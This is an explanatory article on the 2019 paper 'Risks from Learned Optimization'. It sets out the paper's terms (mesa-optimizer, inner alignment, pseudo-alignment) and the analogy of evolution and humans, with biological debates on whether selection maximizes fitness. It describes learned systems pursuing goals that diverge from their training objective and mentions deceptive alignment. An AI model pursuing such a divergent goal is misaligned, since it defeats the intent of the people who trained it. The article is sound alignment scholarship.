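# Evolution as base optimizer and humans as mesa-optimizers in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019)

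## The 2019 paper and its terms

In June 2019, Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant published the theoretical paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Programmers who train a system choose a score for it to do well on. The paper describes how training might produce a system that runs its own search guided by its own goal, which it calls mesa-optimization, and warns that this goal might differ from the score. It gives the example of natural selection, which produced human brains, although humans pursue many things besides the spread of their genes.

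The paper went up on the preprint server arXiv on 5 June 2019 and was last revised on 1 December 2021. The first four authors contributed equally. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, supported the research. The text also appeared as five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), introduced the series on 31 May in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Each post covers one section of the paper: the introduction, the conditions for mesa-optimization, the inner alignment problem, deceptive alignment, and the conclusion with related work.

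"Risks from Learned Optimization" introduces a vocabulary and uses it, without experiments, to address two questions. The first is under what circumstances learned algorithms will be optimizers. The second is which objective such an optimizer will pursue, and how people could align that objective with the score that the programmers chose. Hubinger later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the vocabulary was a large part of the paper's point. The paper ends with a glossary, which is unusual in machine learning.

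### What counts as an optimizer

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies, policies) for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A planning program qualifies because it searches through possible plans for ones that do well on a stated measure. A learning algorithm also qualifies because it searches through possible settings of a model and keeps improving them.

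A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm and compares no alternatives. A human designer optimized it by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues took this example from Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who wrote about it in 2018. They think most image classifiers are not optimizers either. Training reduces a classifier's error, but the finished network is generally not searching for anything when it labels a photograph.

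The definition therefore concerns a system's internal workings, whatever its behavior. Filan, who hosts AXRP, questioned Hubinger about this choice, since training selects mostly on behavior and a behavioral definition might seem easier to work with. Hubinger agreed that training selects mostly on behavior, but replied that behavior during training cannot distinguish a network that searches from one that relies on good rules of thumb, although the two may act very differently in a new situation. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, its built-in leanings toward some solutions (simpler ones, for instance) over others that perform equally well. To judge whether those biases favor optimizers, a researcher has to know what an optimizer looks like internally.

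*Selection vs Control* points out that the 2019 paper's definition of an optimizer covers selection processes, which generate candidates and compare them, but leaves out control processes, which steer toward an outcome as a thermostat does. The essay accepts excluding bottle caps but notes that the definition also excludes much more powerful things. *Risks from Learned Optimization* partly concedes this. Its ultimate concern is any system that pushes the world coherently toward an unsafe objective, and a footnote says it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for that.

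### The remaining terms, in a maze

Hubinger's favorite example, from the AXRP interview, involves programmers who want a neural network that solves mazes. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The training mazes are small, and each has a green arrow at its end. The programmers use gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction improves the network's score for reaching the end of the maze.

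Gradient descent is the *base optimizer* because it searches over settings of the weights, and so over the algorithms that a network of this shape can run. The *base objective* is the criterion it uses to select among them, in this case reaching the end of the maze. The trained network is the *learned algorithm*, a deliberately neutral term. If the network has only acquired a handful of rules, such as following the left-hand wall and backing out of dead ends, it is not an optimizer and has no objective of its own in the paper's sense.

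The trained system may instead trace out candidate paths internally before it moves, and choose among them by where they lead. It is then a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses to rank the paths is its *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that gave good scores, rather than one a programmer wrote down. "Get to the end" and "get to the green arrow" give exactly the same scores in every training maze, so training could produce either.

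Suppose the programmers now give the network larger mazes and put the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network may fail to solve them, go to the end, or navigate competently to the arrow. "Risks from Learned Optimization" warns about the last outcome and calls a mesa-optimizer that behaves this way pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly beyond it. The base objective can't correct this behavior, because once training has finished, the network's actions depend only on its own workings.

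An observer who cannot look inside a system has to infer its goal from its behavior. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the inferred goal the *behavioral objective*, and defines it more precisely as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover (inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a goal that would explain observed behavior). The observer can easily tell whether the goal is the end of the maze or the arrow in the large mazes, but cannot tell in the small ones. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, even the bottle cap, whose objective would be to behave like a bottle cap. Such an objective is uninformative, which is another reason the paper distinguishes the behavioral objective from the mesa-objective.

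"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses "mesa", which it translates from Greek as "below", as the opposite of "meta". A *meta-optimizer* sits one level above the base optimizer and has the task of producing a good one. In the maze project, it might be a second program that tunes the settings of gradient descent. Mesa-optimization happens one level below the base optimizer, without anyone assigning it as a task. The network searches because searching helps it get through mazes. The paper uses "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole network, running a certain type of algorithm, so no small agent has to emerge inside it.

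The *outer alignment* problem is closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. Suppose they want a robot that leads people out of burning buildings, but score it on reaching the end of a maze. A route straight through the fire would get a perfect score. The *inner alignment* problem is closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The arrow-seeking network would be a failure of inner alignment even if the score matched the programmers' intent perfectly. Programmers would have no inner alignment problem if they could reliably keep mesa-optimizers from arising. Otherwise, Hubinger and colleagues argue, they need to solve both problems.

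*Risks from Learned Optimization* predicted mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Its leading illustration of an optimizing network, TreeQN, had a tree search that its designers built in. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that networks can learn to search. It partly reverse-engineers a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, with no planning routine supplied. The paper reports that the network stores its future moves in particular internal channels. The network extends stretches of path forward from the boxes and backward from the target squares, and when a stretch runs into an obstacle, it prunes the last few steps so that another route can emerge. Erasing what the 59 plan-carrying channels had retained from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved puzzles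 by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the plan-carrying channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The Sokoban results fit the search half of the 2019 definition well. They fit the objective half more loosely. When two stretches of path conflict, the one with the stronger activation wins, and calling that a score on an explicitly represented objective takes some interpretation. Not all networks work this way. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a chess-playing network in which learned priors override look-ahead. It discusses the Sokoban results and similar findings of search in synthetic tasks alongside work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found networks doing arithmetic with an ensemble of heuristics. So some networks search on some tasks, and the same network may search only part of the time.

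### Natural selection and inclusive genetic fitness

In the paper's biological example, natural selection takes the place of gradient descent. Minnesota State's *Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter, explains the process with beetles, some green and some brown. Birds eat more of the green ones, so fewer green beetles survive to reproduce. Brown beetles have brown young, so over many generations they make up more and more of the population, without anyone choosing this or any beetle trying to be brown.

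The obvious measure of success in this process is an organism's fitness, its expected number of offspring. By that measure some common behavior makes no sense. Sterile worker ants leave no offspring at all and spend their lives tending the queen's. The biologist William Hamilton resolved the puzzle in 1964. Relatives share genes, so a gene can spread by causing its bearer to help relatives, who have a better than average chance of carrying the same gene. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* sets it out, a gene for helping spreads when

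r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and r is their relatedness: the probability that the two share a given gene through common descent. For full siblings r is 1/2, as it is for parent and child. For full cousins it is 1/8.

Suppose a bird gives up raising one chick of its own and instead helps its full sister raise three more than she could have raised alone. Then r × b is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so the tendency to help will spread. Counting gene copies gives the same answer. Any given gene in the helper had a 1/2 chance of being in its own chick and has a 1/4 chance of being in each of the sister's, so the bird gives up half an expected copy and gains three quarters of one. With only two extra chicks, the gain would equal the loss, and with one, the tendency would die out. If the bird helped a cousin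 instead, the tendency would spread only if the help produced more than eight extra chicks.

An organism's *inclusive genetic fitness* is its effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, stress that each offspring must count only once. Biologists therefore add the three extra chicks, at half weight, to the helper's inclusive fitness and subtract them from the sister's. Without that subtraction, they would predict more helping than selection produces.

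Wild and West say that natural selection leads organisms to look *as if* they were designed to maximize inclusive fitness, and that even this is an approximation, though a very useful one. The bird in the example need not know what a gene is, or even recognize its sister. A habit of helping whoever lives nearby is enough if the neighbors are usually kin.

Biologists still argue over the concept of inclusive fitness. Fromhage and colleagues have proposed replacing it with "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the harms and benefits that an individual receives from its social partners. Wild and West reply that the supposed problems come from a misunderstanding of Hamilton's definition. The dispute matters little to the argument of the 2019 paper, because "Risks from Learned Optimization" claims only that evolution selects for inclusive fitness "to a first approximation".

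### "Optimization daemons"

The worry that goals can drift away from the process that produced them is older than the term "mesa-optimizer", and it was first raised about humans. On December 31, 2003, Wei Dai asked the SL4 mailing list why people don't faithfully serve their genes, pointing to birth control and to rich societies whose birth rates had fallen below replacement. Dai thought this was a bad sign for anyone hoping to build a friendly superintelligence. Few people noticed the message, which Dai later reposted as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, adding that MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

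That is also the likely date of Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, the page that gave the idea its earlier name, according to the LessWrong Wiki's entry of the same title. Arbital is a site of explanatory articles, and the 2019 paper credits the page to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky claims that heavy optimization pressure on a system can turn part of that system into an optimizer in its own right, a "daemon" of the original process. What he calls the classic example is natural selection, which pushed on DNA until it specified brains that could pursue ends by themselves, making humans daemons of natural selection. The machine counterpart is an advanced AI that optimizes one of its internal components so hard that a daemon emerges from it, takes over, and tries to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of free memory.

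Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace this daemon framework, which they considered potentially misleading. They wrote that the term had anthropomorphic connotations because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution. They mention this only in a footnote and do not explain what readers were getting wrong, but their other warnings suggest an answer. A daemon that erupts and seizes control sounds like a creature that lives inside the machine and has a will from the start. In the paper, the base optimizer is an algorithm with no intention of creating an agent, and a mesa-optimizer is just one of the algorithms it might find.

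The new name caught on. The revision history of the LessWrong Wiki's *mesa optimization* entry shows that editors changed its description of humans from optimization daemons of natural selection to mesa-optimizers.

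## How the paper maps evolution and humans onto its terms

"Risks from Learned Optimization" discusses evolution in two paragraphs at the end of section 1.1, shortly after distinguishing the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective. Hubinger and colleagues use the example, which they call an analogy in a footnote, to illustrate the difference between base optimizers and mesa-optimizers outside machine learning and to show that the two can have different objectives.

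"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes evolution as selecting organisms, to a first approximation, by their inclusive genetic fitness "in some environment". This makes evolution the base optimizer and inclusive genetic fitness the base objective. Fitness depends on the environment, as when thick fur helps an animal in a cold climate and harms it in a hot one. Any claim that humans now score badly on fitness therefore applies to a particular environment.

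According to the paper, most organisms are not "trying" to achieve anything. Plants merely follow heuristics, or rules of thumb, that evolution selected in advance. When light falls on one side of a seedling, a growth hormone collects on the other side, the cells there lengthen, and the stem bends toward the light. The seedling never compares directions in which it might grow. The introduction distinguishes a system's purpose (what it is optimized to do) from its goal (what it optimizes for, if anything). A plant has a purpose but no goal, like the maze network that only follows the left-hand wall.

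Human behavior rests partly on heuristics too. Hubinger and colleagues say it also results from goal-directed optimization algorithms that the brain runs, which let humans do things that are completely new from the standpoint of evolution, such as building computers. No early human left more descendants by building a computer, so selection cannot have produced a rule for doing it, and the brain has to work out the steps. Such novel behavior is only indirect evidence of search, because the paper defines optimizers by their internal workings.

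"Risks from Learned Optimization" says that humans tend not to place explicit value on fitness, "at least in terms of caring about their alleles' frequency" (alleles are variants of a gene). It concludes that the objective function stored in the human brain is not the same as evolution's. This holds even for people who badly want children. Having children usually spreads their genes, but they may be just as happy to adopt, and adopting an unrelated child does not make their alleles more frequent.

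A search guided by an objective other than fitness can produce behavior that scores very poorly on fitness. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives one case, a decision not to have children, and calls it a "possible example". Infertility would not illustrate the point, because the low score must come from the person's own search. Someone who compares several ways of living, prefers a childless one and enjoys it has searched competently and got what they wanted, much as the maze network does when it reaches the green arrow.

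The word "possible" is a reasonable hedge because inclusive fitness also counts relatives. Childless people whose help lets their siblings raise enough extra children are not doing badly by this measure, though few can be giving that much help in countries where most families are small. The paper gives no figures on this.

The example fits an earlier argument from evolutionary psychology. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* recounts that evolutionary psychologists in the 1980s and 1990s argued that organisms do not and could not have a general mechanism for maximizing fitness. They therefore considered measuring fitness in present-day populations irrelevant to the study of how humans are adapted.

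### The correspondences, term by term

The passage ends by describing evolution as a base optimizer that produced brains, which are mesa-optimizers and produce behavior "not necessarily aligned with evolution". It doesn't give biological counterparts for several of the paper's other terms. Later sections provide some of these, but readers have to supply the rest themselves.

| Term | Biological counterpart | Where the pairing comes from |
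|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | Evolution by natural selection | The paper, section 1.1 |
| Base objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | The paper, section 1.1, as a first approximation |
| Learned algorithm that is not an optimizer | A plant's heuristics | The paper, section 2.1, which calls them "non-optimizer policies" |
| Mesa-optimizer | Human brains, or humans | The paper, which uses both |
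| Mesa-objective | The objective stored in the brain: food, resources, community, mating and so on | The paper, section 1.1; the list comes from section 3.2 |
| Parameters | The genome | The reader, with support from section 2.2, where evolution "selects DNA strings" |
| Training data | The ancestral environment | The reader; section 3.2 uses the phrase but does not equate the two |
| Deployment | Modern life | The reader |
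| Behavioral objective | The goal an observer would infer from what people do | The reader |
| Inner alignment problem | The gap between fitness and human goals | The reader; the paper defines the term just after the passage |
| Programmers' intentions, and so outer alignment | None | |
| Meta-optimizer | None | |

The paper comes close to pairing the ancestral environment with training data. It says that the things humans care about correlated well with survival and reproduction in "our ancestral environment", which plays the same role here as training data does in the paper's definition of pseudo-alignment.

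Modern life is a less exact match for deployment because humans are, strictly speaking, still in training. In the maze example, training ends and the weights then stay fixed, but natural selection has not ended. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies* finds little empirical support for the idea that selection has mattered less in recent times.

The paper's definition of pseudo-alignment can accommodate this, because the future data on which the two objectives may diverge includes further training as well as testing and deployment. Hubinger made a related argument on AXRP about online learning, in which programmers keep training a system on each new piece of data as it arrives. He said that all the earlier data is in effect the training environment and the new piece is a deployment environment, because the system has to act on it before being trained on it.

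Modern life is then a new batch of data, and natural selection has barely begun to respond to it. If a preference for childlessness is partly heritable, it may become rarer over many generations, but that will not change the goals of anyone who has it now.

### Humans, brains and the missing programmer

Section 1.1 of the paper calls brains the mesa-optimizers. Section 2.1 instead refers to "sufficiently advanced mesa-optimizers, such as humans", and the wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, also uses humans as the example. The two versions are not quite equivalent, because a brain is only one organ of a human. In machine learning, "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network. By that standard, the counterpart should be the whole organism, since evolution selects organisms and organisms leave descendants.

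One reason to treat the brain, rather than the whole person, as the mesa-optimizer is that the search takes place in the brain. Similarly, a robot controlled by a neural network has motors and a battery, but nobody counts those as part of the learned algorithm. The comparison is imperfect, however, because gradient descent changes only the network, whereas natural selection shapes the muscles and the gut along with the brain. Neither the brain nor the whole person matches the machine case completely. This matters little for the claim about misaligned goals, because a person's goals are the same whether one attributes them to the person or to the brain.

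The lack of a programmer matters more, because it leaves outer alignment without a counterpart. Nobody chose inclusive genetic fitness in order to get something else. This holds even when biologists describe natural selection in terms that seem to imply an intention. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, for example, treats natural selection as the principal and organisms as the agents in the economists' principal–agent problem, in which a principal can reach its goals only through agents it controls indirectly. The article notes that selection itself lacks agency, and the only goal one could attribute to it is fitness, which is already the base objective, so there is no further goal that fitness could fail to capture.

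The evolution example therefore illustrates only inner alignment. Evolution also has no wishes about the outcome. People who choose to have no children fail by its criterion, but they have no obligation to meet it. In the machine case, programmers do care about the outcome, and they chose the base objective because they hoped it would produce that outcome.

### The two-level formula

Section 3 of the paper condenses the relation between the two objectives into a pair of equations. The paper credits them to a then-forthcoming work by van Merwijk, which also treats the development of AI agents as a principal–agent problem. In slightly simplified notation:

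θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is a system's parameters, such as a network's weights. A policy, π, is a rule for what to do in each situation. O_base is the base objective, O_mesa is the mesa-objective, E means the expected value, and "argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value.

The second line describes what happens first. The parameters θ produce a mesa-optimizer with a mesa-objective. The mesa-optimizer searches the possible policies and adopts the one that scores best on that objective, which is π_θ. The first line describes the base optimizer, which scores the policies produced by different settings of θ on the base objective and keeps the setting whose policy scores highest.

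O_mesa does not appear in the first line. It affects the outcome only through the policy it produces, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same policy get the same score.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. The system has no other way to light the lamp, and the base objective depends only on whether the lamp is on. One mesa-optimizer's objective is to light the lamp, and another's is to press the button. Both press the button as often as they can, so the base optimizer cannot choose between them. The training environment does contain evidence for the right objective, because the high reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, and so must come from the lamp. But a base optimizer that compares only systems' behavior does not use that evidence.

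The paper states the formula for machine learning, though it allows O_base to be "some fitness function". In a biological reading, θ is a genome, O_mesa is what the organism wants, π_θ is how it behaves in the situations it meets, and O_base is its inclusive genetic fitness. For example, one genome might build an animal that wants sweetness and another an animal that wants calories. As long as ripe fruit is the only sweet food around, both animals eat it and, other things being equal, leave the same number of descendants, so natural selection favors neither genome. Selection can act on the difference only once a sweetener without calories appears, because the first animal may fill up on it while the second ignores it.

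Several of the formula's simplifications matter more in biology. A genome builds a body as well as a brain, so fitness depends on more than the policy. A goal that takes a lot of computation to pursue may also need a larger brain, which uses more energy. Selection can act against that energy use, but this is an effect of the goal and not the goal itself. The formula also assumes that the mesa-optimizer finds the best possible policy for its objective, which real brains do not. It assumes that θ determines the objective, although a genome may specify only how a brain learns. The first line selects a single best θ, while a living population carries many different genomes, none of which need be the best possible one.

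Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had already built a working model with nearly the same two levels and described it in evolutionary terms. Their simulated agents live on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness rises by one for each time step on which it is not hungry, and eating relieves hunger for only one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Each agent learns how to act by trial and error, guided by an internal reward that depends only on whether it is hungry or thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 such reward functions and scored each by the average fitness of the agents that learned under it, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

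A reward that followed only fitness would distinguish hungry from not hungry and ignore thirst. Many other rewards did better. The best one gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, an extra penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst while hungry, but some reward functions penalized thirst so heavily that the agents did not eat often enough.

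In a second experiment, the food was inside boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of each agent's life. The best reward function encouraged agents to open boxes from the beginning, when doing so could not raise their fitness. These agents were ready to eat as soon as the food appeared, while agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes were worth opening.

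These results go further than the lamp example, where the base optimizer could not distinguish the right objective from a wrong one. In the simulations, a process that scored only the fitness of behavior favored internal rewards that differed from fitness. The simulations match the first line of the 2019 formula more closely than the second. Singh and colleagues gave their agents a method for learning which action yields the most reward in each state, but the agents do not compare whole plans, so it is doubtful that they count as optimizers in the paper's sense. The researchers also listed the candidate rewards beforehand and tested them all, whereas natural selection can only act on the variants that mutation and inheritance provide.

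## Whether natural selection is an optimizer by the paper's definition

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the word "optimizer" only for systems that internally search for options scoring high on an explicitly represented objective. A base optimizer must therefore meet this definition, but Hubinger and colleagues do not check whether evolution does. They concede in a footnote that the real situation with evolution is more complicated than their passage suggests, and they say elsewhere that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

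Natural selection fits the search part of the definition well. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction produce new genomes, and the genomes of the organisms that reproduce most become more common. Hubinger and colleagues count genetic algorithms, like gradient descent, as local search methods. A genetic algorithm is a computer program that imitates natural selection by mutating and recombining a population of candidate solutions and copying the best ones into the next round.

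Read literally, the requirement that an optimizer's objective be "explicitly represented" excludes natural selection. A genetic algorithm contains a fitness function, a piece of code that computes a score for each candidate. When a bird eats a green beetle, that beetle has no more young, but nothing has computed a score for it. Biologists can work out the beetles' fitness afterwards from the births and deaths, but their calculation plays no part in the process.

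### Fowler's objections and Byrnes's replies

Stephen Fowler, who writes about AI safety, gave three reasons for thinking that evolution fails the definition. The first, which Fowler rated as weak, is that no separate system does the optimizing. When someone designs a bottle cap, the designer and the cap are separate systems. But evolution is just a change in how common different alleles are, and nobody can point to a distinct thing that carries it out. If the system optimizes itself, it is hard to say whether that system is the environment, all the matter on the Earth's surface, or something else.

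Fowler's second reason is that fitness is not written down anywhere in nature, whereas an engineer can point to the loss function in a training program.

The third is that the direction of selection depends on the population itself, so there may be no fixed quantity that selection increases. If selection can bring a population back to a state it has left, no such quantity can have increased the whole way, just as a ball carried around a closed loop of pumped water can't be moving downhill the whole way.

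Fowler's biological example is the side-blotched lizard. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats, each with a different mating strategy. Orange males take territory from blue males. Blue males guard their mates closely, which defeats yellow males, who mate by stealth. Yellow males succeed against orange males, whose territories are too large to guard well. When one color is common, the color that beats it has an advantage, so the mix of colors cycles. A score that depends only on this mix can't rise at every step of the cycle, because it returns to its starting value when the mix does.

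The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes did not deny these differences but asked which argument about AI depended on them. He could not think of any conclusion that would change based on whether an optimization process has a system in charge of it.

Byrnes answered the point about the missing score with a line of computer code that repeatedly replaces a number y as follows:

y → y × (1.5 − x × y² / 2)

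This is Newton's method for finding 1/√x. If x is 4 and y starts at 0.4, the next values are 0.472 and 0.498, and y soon settles at 0.5. The code finds the y that minimizes the difference between x and 1/y², but it never computes this objective because someone worked out the update rule beforehand. Similarly, two training programs that make identical changes to a network's weights will produce the same network, even if only one of them calculates its objective.

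Byrnes guessed that Hubinger and colleagues had included the requirement to rule out trivial cases. Like the bottle cap, a rock is optimal by the objective of behaving exactly as it does, so a careless definition would count rocks as optimizers. Byrnes suggested that rocks could also be excluded by a looser requirement, that a person be able to deduce the objective fairly directly from the mechanism, without running the process to see what it produces. Natural selection arguably meets this requirement, because anyone who knows that organisms vary, that offspring resemble their parents and that some variants reproduce more than others can infer roughly what the process favors.

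Byrnes's example of a moving target was AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its opponent changed throughout training, and so did the best way to play. One can say that the objective was always checkmate and only the moves that led to it changed, but the same is true of inclusive fitness. AlphaZero settled into very strong play, but Byrnes saw no reason why an optimizer must settle instead of cycling. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them, and the two can get stuck in a loop where the same few fakes keep coming back.

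Fowler replied that the AlphaZero example had greatly weakened the argument, because any reasonable definition should count AlphaZero's training as optimization, and similar training on a different game might well cycle. Fowler therefore gave up the idea that evolution differs in kind from other optimizers, but kept one distinction. AlphaZero's program contains the conditions for checkmate, and a programmer could edit them. The nearest equivalent in nature would be to change the environment so that different organisms thrived, which would not edit a stored objective.

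Fowler still thought that the "explicitly represented" part of the definition needed changing. That seems right, because, as Fowler had pointed out, when people rate a machine learning model's outputs directly, their preferences are not represented inside the training system either. The requirement is more useful for mesa-optimizers, since inner alignment is about the objective that a trained network itself uses, whereas a base optimizer matters for which systems it keeps.

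### Hawks and doves

Byrnes's answer about the moving target assumes that selection pushes toward inclusive fitness throughout. Biologists have long disagreed about whether selection maximizes fitness, partly because they mean different things by that claim. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* separates claims about the average fitness of a population from claims about individuals. At either level, a biologist may claim that selection moves toward a maximum or that evolution reaches equilibrium only at a maximum.

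The hawk-dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology, shows how much the two levels can differ. Animals meet in pairs over food that adds 2 units of fitness. Two doves share it and get 1 each. A hawk takes everything from a dove. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of gaining 2 units or losing 4 to injury, for an average of −1. These payoffs are added to a baseline number of offspring.

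| Animal's strategy | Payoff against a hawk | Payoff against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction p of the population are hawks and the animals meet at random, a hawk's average payoff is 2 − 3p and a dove's is 1 − p. In a population of doves, everyone gets 1. A single mutant hawk gets 2, so hawks spread. They keep spreading until they make up half the population, where both types average 0.5. Beyond that point doves do better, so the half-and-half mix is stable.

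Selection alone lowers the population's mean payoff, 1 − 2p², at every step, from 1 to 0.5. The population ends at a Nash equilibrium, where no animal could do better by switching strategy, given what the others are doing. Birch notes that mean fitness is rarely at its maximum in such an equilibrium. In this example both claims about the population's average fail, but each individual does maximize its payoff in the limited sense of making the best response to the others.

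R. A. Fisher's 1930 theorem seems to contradict this, because it equates the rate of increase in mean fitness with a measure of genetic variation in fitness, which cannot be negative. In 1972 George Price interpreted the theorem as true but describing only part of the change in mean fitness, the part that would occur if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same.

Suppose hawks increase from 10% to 20% of the population. The mean payoff falls from 0.98 to 0.92, because every animal now meets more hawks. If hawks had kept their original average payoff of 1.7 and doves theirs of 0.9, the extra hawks would have raised the mean to 1.06. Birch objects to calling that rise the effect of selection, because selection also changed the payoffs.

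### The case for individual maximization, and its limits

The biologist Alan Grafen, in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (2008), calls the focus on a population's mean fitness a "false trail". Biologists who say that selection optimizes fitness usually mean that an organism's traits look as if someone had chosen them, from the traits it could have had, to maximize its own reproductive success. Mean fitness is not a trait of any organism, so Grafen thinks the proofs that it can fall are irrelevant. In his own work, he proves mathematical links between changes in gene frequencies and this kind of individual optimization.

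Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, reply that Grafen's links between selection and optimality hold even where selection fails to produce the best available organisms. In the textbook example, people in places with malaria do best with one copy of the sickle-cell gene, which helps them resist malaria without causing the disease that two copies cause. On average, only half the children of two such people also have one copy, so the population settles into a stable mix in which many people have a less favorable combination. Okasha and Paternotte conclude that biologists who treat organisms as well optimized are assuming that such genetic obstacles are rare or that evolution eventually gets around them. Grafen's proofs do not justify this assumption, though the success of those biologists' research may.

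*Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) models pairs of relatives in which each organism either helps the other or does not. If costs and benefits are additive, helping spreads exactly when it would be chosen by a rational player who values its own payoff plus r times its partner's, where r is their relatedness. This supports the idea that organisms behave as if maximizing inclusive fitness, although another way of weighting the payoffs makes the same predictions.

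The match can fail when the effects of helping do not simply add up. Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by 2 and raises its partner's by 3, organisms that help each other each gain an extra 2, and r is 1/2. A helper that meets a non-helper loses 2 and gains half of 3 through its relative, a total of −0.5, so the rational player refuses to help. But while the gene for helping is rare, half of a helper's partners are also helpers. A helper gets 3 from those meetings and −2 from the others, an average of 0.5. Non-helpers almost always meet each other and get about 0, so helping spreads anyway.

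Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, object that Okasha and Martens did not use Hamilton's definition, which counts only the effects that an organism causes. They also argue that new variants usually differ from the rest of the population in how often they do something. If a variant helps on 1% of occasions, two partners of that variant help each other on only one occasion in 10,000. The bonus for mutual help therefore has little effect, and the variant loses out, as inclusive fitness predicts. Levin and Grafen prove that when organisms can mix strategies in this way, each one maximizes its inclusive fitness at equilibrium, given the behavior of the rest of the population.

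Their formula also works for hawks and doves that are full siblings. If siblings play hawk with probability p, an animal that switches from dove to hawk changes its own payoff by 1 − 2p and its sibling's by −1 − 2p. Adding half of the second figure to the first gives 0.5 − 3p, which is zero when p is 1/6, so siblings should play hawk one time in six. Their mean payoff is then about 0.94, much closer to the doves' original 1 but still below it.

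Defenders of inclusive fitness often rely on the assumption that differences are small. *The inclusive fitness controversy* accepts that the concept's assumptions are questionable as exact claims, but defends inclusive fitness as the criterion for improvement when complex adaptations build up through tiny changes. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, also concede its theoretical weaknesses but argue that social biology could hardly do without it.

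Wild and West argue that selection can maximize a quantity only if individual organisms control it and selection favors genes that increase it. The mean payoff in the hawk-dove game meets neither condition. Inclusive fitness comes close enough to meeting both to justify the 2019 paper's phrase "to a first approximation", as long as the claim is about individuals.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

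Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, objects to saying that evolution optimized humans for fitness at all. According to Sotala, selection favors particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favors them.

Sotala imagines a breeder who likes light-colored moths. In a population of 100, color depends on a single gene with a light version and a dark version, and 60% of the copies are light. The breeder mates all 36 light moths, three quarters of the 48 intermediate ones and half of the 16 dark ones. The light version makes up 67.5% of the copies in the next generation. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the fitness of each version, meaning the number of copies left per original copy, is 45 for light and 32.5 for dark.

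It would be odd to say the breeder was optimizing for fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and whichever color the breeder preferred would have had the higher fitness. Fitness is calculated the same way if birds do the selecting.

In nature the favored trait also keeps changing. Most peppered moths in England were light until soot darkened the cities and made dark moths harder for birds to see. When the air became cleaner, light moths took over again. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors, along with an antidote that protects them from it. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, which makes the toxin worth having again.

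One reply to Sotala is that natural selection does not favor traits arbitrarily. The breeder could have picked a color at random and bred moths for it. In the wild, soot changed which moths birds could find, and the color that helped moths survive became common. Survival and reproduction explain both the shift to dark moths and the shift back, whereas "selection for dark color" explains only the first.

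Sotala compares the bacteria to a Go program that programmers reward for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. The comparison does not seem right, because in every phase the bacteria that leave the most descendants become more common. Dropping the toxin is more like a change of tactics than a change in what counts as winning.

Sotala's argument also applies to some machine learning. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, the reward determines how much each action changes the network's weights. One could therefore say, as a commenter on Sotala's essay did, that reward measures how strongly training reinforces an action and is not the target of training. Someone objected in a separate comment to calling fitness a "reward function", because the two work in very different ways. Whether or not fitness and reward count as targets, the argument does not by itself distinguish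 evolution from reinforcement learning.

### Copies of molecules or of traits

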